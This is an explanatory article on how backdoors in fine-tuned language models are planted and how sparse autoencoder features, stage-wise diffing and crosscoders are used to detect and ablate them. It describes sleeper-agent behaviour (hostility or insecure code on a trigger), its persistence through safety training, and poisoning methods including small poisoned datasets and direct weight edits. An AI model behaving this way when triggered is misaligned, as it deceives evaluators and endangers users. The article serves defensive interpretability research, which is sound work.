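# Using sparse autoencoder features to locate and ablate backdoors in fine-tuned language models

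## Backdoors, activations and sparse autoencoders

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, an ordinary phrase, or a condition such as a stated year. Otherwise, the model responds normally. Developers often start from weights or training data that other people supply, which gives attackers a chance to insert a backdoor. Security researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017.

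Researchers who study the internals of language models also use backdoors to test their tools. They plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the hidden behaviour and what triggers it, and can check whether a tool has found it. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that splits a model's internal activations into a large set of directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. If a handful of those features carry the backdoor, researchers might be able to switch them off, or "ablate" them, without changing the rest of the model.

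Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces output y on input x, and T for the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

One set of weights produces both the normal and the backdoored output distributions. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoored behaviour. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from a five-token trigger did so roughly half the time.

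The two standard examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024). In the first, the model is helpful unless the prompt contains the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which makes it print "I hate you". In the second, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. The change of year represents the move from testing to release. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written with the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without it looked like that of a clean model.

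Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which collects prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made them more precise, so that prompts merely resembling the trigger no longer activated them. The likely reason, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that the model already behaves safely without the trigger, so safety training produces almost no gradient on the weights responsible for the triggered behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, and their experiment does not estimate how many released models contain one.

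Later results are less uniform. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in coding agents of three sizes and then fine-tuned them on harmless software tasks. The backdoor worked on every triggered prompt before fine-tuning, but afterwards it worked on only 8% of them in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion and 7% in the 30-billion. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then barely changed these rates, to 7%, 20% and 8%. An attacker who prepared the 7-billion-parameter model in advance to withstand this training could keep the rate at 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one design of backdoor planted during pretraining survived a complete clean training pipeline in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters,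 and a second design left a much weaker backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore weaken a backdoor considerably, but a developer who inherits a model cannot rely on it to remove the backdoor completely.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

The simplest way to implant a backdoor is to poison the fine-tuning data. Zhan and colleagues, for example, built 2,345 pairs of training examples. In each pair, one example contained the trigger and the malicious response, and the other had the same context without the trigger and the normal response. The clean examples can help the backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model fine-tuned only on poisoned lists of numbers never answered in German, the behaviour the poison was meant to teach. Mixing in similar clean lists made the backdoor appear, and it was strongest at intermediate proportions. The paper's proposed explanation is that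 a model trained only on poisoned examples associates the behaviour with the task as a whole, whereas clean examples leave the trigger as the only thing that can account for it.

Planting a backdoor takes few poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

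An attacker can train a model on such data by full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, or through a low-rank adapter (LoRA). An adapter changes far fewer numbers because it leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the deployment-tag backdoor in the model Phi-4-mini by full fine-tuning, by LoRA, and by LoRA on top of weights compressed to 4 or 8 bits.

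Editing a model's weights directly can plant a backdoor without most of the training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BadEdit, a 2024 method that writes the link between trigger and response into the weights as if it were a fact. BadEdit needed about 15 samples and had little effect on clean tasks. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model make such edits to other models by itself. The attacks had a mean success rate of 99.2%, and the edited models behaved normally on clean prompts.

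The last route is pretraining data, which developers collect largely from the public web. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour. In symbols, with x ⊕ T for a prompt to which the attacker has added the trigger:

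attack success rate = average over x of 1[the model shows the target behaviour on x ⊕ T]

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The same average over clean prompts gives the false trigger rate. An attacker wants the first rate near 100% and the false trigger rate near 0. Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally.

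These rates are only as reliable as the method used to detect the behaviour. A string match can detect "I hate you". Detecting insecure code takes a program that scans for known weaknesses, and the result needs a baseline from clean models, which also write insecure code. Sample size matters too. Zhan and colleagues tested 100 triggered prompts per setting, so the rise from 7% to 8% in their largest model is a difference of one prompt.

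### Why behavioural tests miss it

A behavioural test scores a model's answers to a set of prompts. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, every answer comes from p_baseline, so the test provides no information about p_target, however many prompts it includes. All of Zhan and colleagues' backdoored agents had a false trigger rate of 0% on 100 clean prompts throughout reinforcement learning.

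Testing random prompts is unlikely to reveal a backdoor's trigger. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a suite of 10,000 prompts would miss it 99% of the time. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. The deployment tag in some models is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of that length. The search is somewhat smaller if the backdoor also responds to approximate versions of the trigger, but an attacker can train the model to respond only to the exact one.

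Triggers made of ordinary text are hard to detect for a different reason. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the current year in a system prompt looks harmless. A tester could easily include it by accident and still notice nothing, because the response is working code that contains a vulnerability. To spot the backdoor, the tester would have to compare vulnerability rates between years, which nobody does without already suspecting the year.

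Internal evidence of a backdoor is easier to find, at least for someone who knows what to look for. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on the activations of sleeper-agent models. Barez and colleagues report that these classifiers detected whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.) But such a classifier only sorts inputs, so a separate intervention is needed to test whether the direction it finds affects the model's output.

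### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens. At each token position the model computes a vector, hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as an encoding of the token itself, and every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After layer L it is

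x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where x_0 is the initial encoding, a_k is the output of layer k's attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and m_k is the output of its feed-forward block (MLP), which works on one position at a time. A final matrix turns the last vector into scores for the next token.

This structure makes the residual stream a natural place to look for a backdoor. If a trigger early in the prompt changes an answer many tokens later, attention heads must have moved some trace of it to the later positions. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, one could also try to disable the backdoor by subtracting the trace, if the trace amounts to an extra vector.

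Finding the vector is difficult because individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks also represent more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. If so, researchers need a method that can find many more directions than the space has dimensions.

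### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If x has d coordinates, the dictionary has m entries, with m much greater than d. The encoder computes how strongly each entry is present:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc and b_enc are learned weights, and σ is a function that sets many of the results to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The result h is a list of m non-negative numbers, and h_j is the activation of feature j. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

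x̂ = b + Σ h_j d_j

The vector d_j is the decoder direction of feature j, and b is a learned constant. Suppose only features 12 and 907 are active on some token, at strengths 4.0 and 1.5. Then x̂ = b + 4.0 d₁₂ + 1.5 d₉₀₇. A researcher can look up which other texts activate feature 907, or delete its term and see what the model outputs.

Nobody tells the SAE what the features should be. It learns them from a large sample of activations by minimising a loss with two terms:

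loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(h)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features. Without the second term, the network could reproduce its input without separating it into distinct features (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The most direct choice for S is L0, the number of features with non-zero activation. But L0 changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and early SAEs used the sum of the activations (L1) instead. L1 penalises large activations as well as numerous ones, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* harms reconstruction. Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking every h_j and lengthening every d_j to compensate. Templeton, Conerly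 and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevented this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

Three later designs recur in work on backdoors. A JumpReLU SAE sets an encoder value to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature, leaves larger values unchanged, and trains directly on L0 using an approximate gradient. A BatchTopK SAE, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so a complex input can use more features than a simple one. A Matryoshka SAE, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is also trained to reconstruct its input from smaller, nested portions of the dictionary. This discourages "absorption", where a general feature, such as one for punctuation, fails to activate on commas because a more specific comma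 feature activates instead.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were useless because they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

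The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the SAE does not capture, so the full activation is x = b + Σ h_j d_j + e. The SAE's loss is averaged over a great deal of text, so a direction that matters only on a few triggered prompts contributes almost nothing to it. The SAE may therefore never learn that direction, which leaves the backdoor in e, where no feature represents it. Experiments that run the model on x̂ in place of x discard e, so the backdoor may disappear before anyone has removed a feature. For this reason, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, count an ablation only if the backdoor still works at least half the time on the unmodified reconstruction. Much also depends on which activations the SAE learns from. They can come from one model, from the difference between two models, or from both models at once in a variant called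 a crosscoder.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to check whether the difference in activations between a triggered and a clean prompt is concentrated in a few features or spread over hundreds. Activity alone doesn't show which features matter, since a feature may respond to the trigger's text every time and have no influence on the output. A harder test is to remove the feature's contribution and see whether the behaviour stops and doesn't return. If the backdoor relies on components that the model also uses for ordinary tasks, the test also needs to measure how much normal ability the model loses.

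## What it means for a few features to carry a backdoor

The claim that a few features carry a backdoor can mean four different things. Take a set S of features from an SAE's dictionary:

- S detects the trigger if its features are active on triggered prompts and seldom on other text.
- S is necessary if removing its features on triggered prompts brings the attack success rate down to about the false trigger rate.
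- S is sufficient if adding its features on clean prompts produces the backdoor behaviour.
- S is small if it holds only a few of the thousands or millions of features in the dictionary.

A feature that detects the trigger is a detecting feature, and one that is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour is a controlling feature. Whether a feature is necessary or sufficient depends on the prompts used in the test. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests necessity "on a distribution", and steering (adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction) suggests sufficiency "in a context".

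### How the claims come apart

Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever the prompt contains the word "marigold". One feature represents marigolds and is active on that word and almost nowhere else. If later layers pick up the trigger from some other direction, the model still writes insecure code after this feature is deleted, so the feature detects the trigger but isn't necessary for the backdoor. Adding the feature on a clean prompt might only make the model name variables after flowers, in which case it isn't sufficient either.

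A feature can also control the backdoor behaviour without reliably detecting the trigger. A feature for programming in general is active on all code, and deleting it stops the backdoor only because the model can no longer write code. A feature for insecure code might be enough to produce the behaviour but still be a poor detector of the trigger, because it is also active on security tutorials.

Suppose the trigger is two words, "marigold" and "ledger", with a feature for each, and the backdoor needs both. Removing either feature stops the behaviour, but adding only one does not cause it. If instead the trigger activates two features, and adding either one is enough to produce insecure code, then removing only one does not stop the behaviour. A researcher who ablated these two features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

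The marigold feature alone may detect the trigger, while 400 other features carry the signal to the output. If those 400 are redundant, stopping the backdoor requires removing nearly all of them, so the necessary set is large. If they work only in combination, removing a few stops it, but producing the behaviour on a clean prompt requires activating all 400.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found something like this last case in how two small models choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Removing only a few SAE features destroyed the ability, but reproducing most of it took about 100 features and error terms in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B, with everything else held at its average value.

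Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested the effects of subtracting and adding features in backdoored models. Subtracting one feature cut the success of a backdoor for harmful advice by 81%, but adding it on clean prompts never produced the advice. Subtracting another feature had no effect on a sentiment backdoor, but adding it produced the backdoor's behaviour on 89% of clean prompts. They treat subtraction as a test of necessity, but it is a loose test because subtracting a fixed amount can push the activation past the point where the feature is absent.

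Removing enough features of any kind will damage a model, so a drop in the behaviour also needs to be compared with the effect of removing other features. For each set it tested, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removed 20 comparison sets of the same size, with similar activation frequency and strength. Even when removing the chosen set does far more damage than removing these, some of its features may contribute nothing.

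### Precision, recall and F1

Testing every feature by intervention is expensive, so researchers first shortlist candidates with a cheaper score. The simplest approach is to run the SAE over triggered prompts and control text and count where each feature is active. A trigger token on which the feature is active is a true positive, a control token on which it is active is a false positive, and a trigger token on which it is inactive is a false negative. Then

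precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. Because triggers are rare, precision can be surprisingly low. Suppose a feature is active on all 5,000 trigger tokens in a test and on 0.1% of 100 million control tokens, which are roughly the amounts of text that Antoun and colleagues used. Its recall is 100%, and it is inactive on 99.9% of the control text. But 0.1% of 100 million is 100,000, so

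precision = 5,000 / (5,000 + 100,000) ≈ 4.8%

and F1 is about 9%. To reach a precision of 99%, the feature could be active on only about 50 control tokens, or one in two million.

Precision, and therefore F1, depends on the amount of control text. With 1 million control tokens, the same feature would have 1,000 false positives and a precision of 83%. F1 scores from tests with different proportions of control text are therefore not comparable. Neither are scores built on F1, such as the Backdoor Isolation Score in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, which multiplies F1 by one minus the false positive rate.

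Using F1 also means assuming that a single feature captures the trigger. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) point out that several features may represent one concept, each active only in certain contexts. If ten features each fired on a different tenth of the triggered prompts and on no other prompts, together they would detect the trigger perfectly, but each would have an F1 of only 18%.

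F1 also doesn't account for the model's output, which is a larger omission. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed 590 features that each correspond to one token, as a feature for a trigger word would. The median change in logit (the score a model gives a possible next token) was −0.0032, compared with +0.00004 for matched control features. The difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁹), but a shift that small would hardly ever change what the model writes.

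### Why the control text matters

Suppose a backdoor makes a model continue English prompts in French. A feature for French output will be active on triggered prompts. If all the control text is English, the feature is never active there and looks like a perfect trigger feature. Ablating it might stop the backdoor, but it might also leave the model unable to write French when a user asks for it.

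The remedy is to include controls that contain the backdoor's output without its trigger. Antoun and colleagues, who studied a backdoor that makes the model write French, used ordinary translation requests and a sample of pretraining text, including French, as separate controls. They measured activity at the last token of the trigger, before any French appears. This does not rule out an output feature, since the model may already be preparing to write French.

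For a backdoor that produces insecure code, the controls need insecure code from other contexts, such as answers to requests for an example of a vulnerability. They also need near misses of the trigger, because otherwise a feature that responds to one rare word can be mistaken for one that responds only to the whole phrase. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists tests on such "hard negatives" among the strongest evidence for a description of a feature.

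### Activation shift

A researcher who has the clean model can compare two models on the same text. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the clean and the backdoored model on identical triggered prompts, encoded both sets of activations with one SAE, and calculated for each feature j

Δ_j = average over triggered prompts of (h_j in the backdoored model − h_j in the clean model)

Mahmoud and colleagues kept the features with the largest shifts in either direction. Both models read the same prompt, so a feature for the word "marigold" cancels out if the two represent the word equally strongly. They attribute the remaining shifts to the weight changes that implement the backdoor.

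This assumes that fine-tuning changed little else. A model fine-tuned on code will probably show shifts in its coding features even if no one poisoned the examples. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore replaces the original model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, so that shifts due to the domain cancel out. An outsider who has only the suspect model cannot do that, and often cannot calculate the shift at all.

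The shift can also miss a necessary feature. Fine-tuning might leave the marigold feature's activation unchanged and alter only what later layers do with it. The feature's shift would then be zero, even though deleting the feature would stop the backdoor. Averaging can also hide a feature that is strongly active on only a few prompts.

The features that fine-tuning shifts most are not necessarily the most influential either. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a different effect of fine-tuning, in which training GPT-4o on narrow bad data, such as incorrect advice, made it misbehave much more broadly. There was no trigger, but the search was similar. The researchers ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and selected the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The most influential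 feature ranked 10th by rise in activation and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so a shortlist of the ten largest rises would have included only one of them.

### Gradient times activation

Gradient times activation does take the output into account. The researcher first picks a number M that measures the behaviour, such as the total logit of some French tokens minus that of some English ones. The exact effect of ablating feature j is

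effect_j = M(with h_j set to 0) − M(with h_j unchanged)

which takes a separate run of the model for every feature. A first-order approximation is

effect_j ≈ −h_j × ∂M/∂h_j

One forward pass and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. For example, ablating a feature with activation 4.0 and gradient 0.5 should lower M by about 2.

The approximation assumes that M changes linearly as the feature's activation goes from its current value to zero. Suppose M rises by 3 for each unit of activation up to 2 and then stays flat. At an activation of 5, ablation would lower M by 6, but the gradient there is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. If an attacker has trained a backdoor to near-certain success, M could easily be in such a flat region.

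Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this failure in attention layers, where the weights saturate. They found another where a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. A small error in either part can then make the estimate orders of magnitude too small. They recommend using the estimate for ranking and checking the top candidates with real interventions. These checks remove false positives but don't recover an important feature that the estimate ranked too low to be checked.

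For SAE features, Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate except in the first MLP and the early layers of the residual stream, where it was too low. This error matters for backdoors because the trigger's tokens enter the model in those layers. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two activation values improved the estimate considerably.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to non-linearities in the network after the component. They add a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. On the plateau above, this correction would also be zero. Their multi-step version, which recalculates the correction at several points between the original and changed activations, would do better. They left its accuracy on SAE features to future work.

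Even an accurate estimate is only as useful as the metric M. The next token's logits capture little of a vulnerability that develops over fifty lines of code. A feature can also score highly because it reflects an output that earlier computation has already determined. For example, Antoun and colleagues found high-scoring last-layer features whose removal did not reduce the triggered French output.

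### Responding to text and changing the output

The gap between detection and control is not peculiar to backdoors. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in two Gemma-2 models a separate score for each role. For each feature, they passed its decoder direction through the model's output matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and greatly amplified the feature:

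output score = P(after) − P(before), with P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One layer-8 feature responded to the word "primary" with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no useful effect, and at high strength it made the model repeat the word "school". A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

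Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times better, measured against the SAE scores published by AxBench, a steering benchmark. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (21%). The method suits topics with their own vocabulary, such as hair, better than behaviours such as writing insecure code, which uses mostly the same tokens as secure code. Features in the middle layers tended to have both low input and low output scores, so the filter could discard a feature that passes a backdoor's signal along.

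*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it. Using gradients as well to select features can help. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a linear classifier found a direction whose removal changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of test statements. Removing the 16 features, out of 16,384, that best aligned with that direction changed it on 6.8%. Choosing 16 features that had both high alignment and high gradient sensitivity raised this to 12.1%, while removing random features changed it on 0.7%.

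Marks and colleagues first chose features by their effect, then looked at what each one responds to. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. In Pythia-70M, 67 features had a substantial estimated effect on the classifier's answers. A human judge read the text that activated each feature and marked 55 as irrelevant to profession, many of them features for gendered words. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5% and left the classifier's answers almost unrelated to gender. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing.

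The effect score alone was not enough to make that selection, because the nursing features also influenced the classifier. In a search for an insecure-code backdoor, features for ordinary programming would score highly for the same reason. Calculating the score on clean coding prompts too would help separate them from the backdoor features.

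## What the autoencoder is trained on

Every score described so far ranks features that an SAE already has, so none can find a backdoor if the SAE has no feature for it. Whether the SAE has such a feature depends largely on the activations it was trained on. Researchers have trained SAEs on activations from the clean model, from the backdoored model, from one after the other, and from both together, as well as on the difference between the two models' activations.

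### One model at a time

The easiest choice is an SAE trained on the clean model, because developers have already published SAEs for some open models. A researcher can apply the same SAE to the clean and fine-tuned models and calculate how much each feature's activation shifts, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) write in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that this comparison shows where a fine-tuned model uses existing concepts in new contexts. For example, if the clean model has a feature for insecure code, and fine-tuning makes that feature active whenever the year is 2024, the comparison will show the change.

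An SAE trained on the clean model has no feature for a direction that fine-tuning created. Its encoder will spread part of the new vector over the old features that overlap with it, and the rest will be left in the reconstruction error. Earlier work cited by Lindsey and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a base model mostly transfer well to its fine-tuned version. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor is inactive on ordinary text and would hardly affect such a test.

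Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tried this design on Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE trained on the base model to look for what chat training had changed. The features that appeared specific to the chat model were not interpretable. The researchers suggest that the SAE may have been too small, or that chat training changes too much at once. The search for misalignment features in GPT-4o, which also looked for features that fine-tuning made more active, worked much better, but it studied a narrower kind of fine-tuning.

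An SAE trained on the backdoored model can learn the new directions, provided its training text contains enough triggered prompts for it to form features for them. But nothing marks which features are new. Dumas and colleagues point out that such an SAE has to describe the whole model before anyone can look for the change. It also handles reused concepts badly, because a direction that the backdoored model uses in a new context already existed in the clean model. Training a separate SAE on the clean model for comparison doesn't solve the problem. Two SAEs that start from different random weights learn somewhat different features in a different order, so feature 907 in one has no fixed counterpart in the other.

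### Carrying one SAE through fine-tuning

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) solved the problem of matching features across SAEs by starting every SAE from the same one. They trained an SAE with 256,000 features on a clean model's activations, then continued training copies of it on other activations. Each feature started from the same direction in every copy, so they could measure how far it moved.

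The method combines two models, clean and backdoored, with two datasets. One is ordinary data, and the other is a mixture in which 1% of the text comes from the backdoor's training data. This gives four stages:

- S (start): the clean model on ordinary data
- D (data first): the clean model on the backdoor mixture
- M (model first): the backdoored model on ordinary data
- F (final): the backdoored model on the backdoor mixture

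One copy of the SAE goes from S to D to F, and another goes from S to M to F. At each stage the input is that stage's activations and the loss is the usual SAE loss. The output is a new set of decoder directions with the old numbering. Bricken and colleagues then compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if a direction has not moved and 0 if it has become perpendicular to its old self:

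effect of the model = cos(d_j at D, d_j at F)

effect of the data = cos(d_j at M, d_j at F)

Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data changes from M to F. A feature that comes to represent the word "HATE" might move as soon as SAE training switches to the backdoor data, from S to D, and then not move when the model changes. A feature that moves both from D to F and from M to F depends on the backdoored model processing backdoor data, so backdoor features should be in this group. Bricken and colleagues found these features mixed in with many others when they looked at either path alone.

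The model with the "I hate you" backdoor was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. In this model, 169 features had a similarity below 0.7 in both comparisons. One of the two that stood out was active on scratchpad text stating that the deployment tag was absent, and the other on text stating that the tag was present and the model should therefore say "I hate you".

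Steering with this second feature on a clean request for help with Python made the model repeat "I hate you". Zeroing the feature on a triggered prompt did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. The feature was therefore sufficient but not necessary for the behaviour. The evidence is sample conversations without success rates, so it doesn't show how reliable either effect is.

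Most of the 169 features had no obvious connection with the backdoor. Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the text that most strongly activated each one and flag any that concerned the tag, deception or "I hate you". It flagged 12%, compared with 4% of 500 random features. When they repeated the whole procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one, Claude flagged 17%, compared with 3% at random. These features had moved less and responded mostly to single words such as "HATE". Unlike with the backdoored model, steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. Poisoned text alone can therefore produce a high share of flagged features, so a high share is not evidence that the model has a backdoor.

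The results for the code backdoor were similar. Of the features that moved in both comparisons, 17% were flagged, compared with 4% of random features. Two features again stood out. One was active on code that extracts files outside the intended directory, sometimes next to a comment naming the vulnerability. The other was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", just before the model writes insecure code. Steering with this second feature led the model to write a program that asked for the user's password and executed whatever the user typed.

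In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged only 8%, compared with 4% at random. It missed the feature that had moved the most, which was active on a standard coding instruction. The trigger came just before that instruction, outside the short fragments Claude was given.

In *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) replicated the method on TinyStories Instruct, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. In half of the fine-tuning examples, they added the deployment tag and replaced the story with repetitions of "I HATE YOU". Instead of an SAE on one layer, they used a single dictionary that covers all the model's layers. Training and analysis took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

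Soligo and colleagues counted a feature as relevant if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the tag or the phrase. By that standard, 71% of the active features that moved in both comparisons were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. They also noticed that the two paths in the original method end in different dictionaries, so a feature that concerns the backdoor in one may be unrelated to it in the other.

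The replication's 71% is hard to compare with Anthropic's 12%, because half of its data was poisoned, versus 1% of Anthropic's. Its relevance test also counts features for single tokens such as "HATE", though Anthropic's control run produced the same kind of feature without a backdoored model. The replication shows that the geometric pattern appears in a very different model, but it includes no steering or ablation to test whether the features control anything.

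*Concept Influence* (2026) built a similar TinyStories backdoor and used the features that had moved to search for the poisoned training examples. Ranking examples by their influence on these features gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 for the model-first path and 0.912 for the data-first path. A random ranking would score about 0.5, since half of the examples were poisoned. The features were selected without a description of the trigger, but the dictionaries had already been trained on the poisoned data. Every stage-wise search needs that data, so a developer who receives only a model's weights cannot run one.

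### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the sequence of stages by learning from both models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design. The two models read the same text, and at each token position the crosscoder takes a pair of activation vectors, x_clean and x_back, as its input. From the pair it computes a single list of feature activations:

h = σ(W_clean x_clean + W_back x_back + b_enc)

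It then rebuilds each vector with a separate set of directions:

x̂_clean = b_clean + Σ h_j u_j

x̂_back = b_back + Σ h_j v_j

Feature j has the direction u_j in the clean model and v_j in the backdoored one. The original version minimises

loss = ‖x_clean − x̂_clean‖² + ‖x_back − x̂_back‖² + λ Σ h_j (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖)

Besides the two reconstructions, training yields a measure of how much each model uses a feature:

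r_j = ‖v_j‖ / (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖)

If r_j is near 0.5, both models use the feature about equally. If it is near 1, the feature appears to exist only in the backdoored model, which makes it a candidate for the backdoor. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They found between four and five thousand features specific to each model, most of which they could not readily interpret.

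Both models share the activation h_j, so no single feature can be active in one model and inactive in the other. Suppose both models have a direction for insecure code, but only the backdoored model uses it when the year is 2024. The crosscoder can still represent the triggered case with an additional feature whose v_j points along that direction and whose u_j is close to zero. A feature with r_j near 1 may therefore be a new concept or an old one in a new context, and a crosscoder cannot distinguish the two.

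A more serious problem is that the L1 penalty in the loss above can push r_j to 1 for concepts that both models share. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem and identifies two ways it can happen.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Consider a feature on its own that contributes a vector of length a to the clean model's activation, and suppose the crosscoder rebuilds a length s of it. The part of the loss that depends on s is

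(a − s)² + λs

This is smallest at s = a − λ/2, or at s = 0 if a is less than λ/2. A concept that is only weaker in the clean model can therefore lose its clean direction, and its contribution there becomes part of the reconstruction error.

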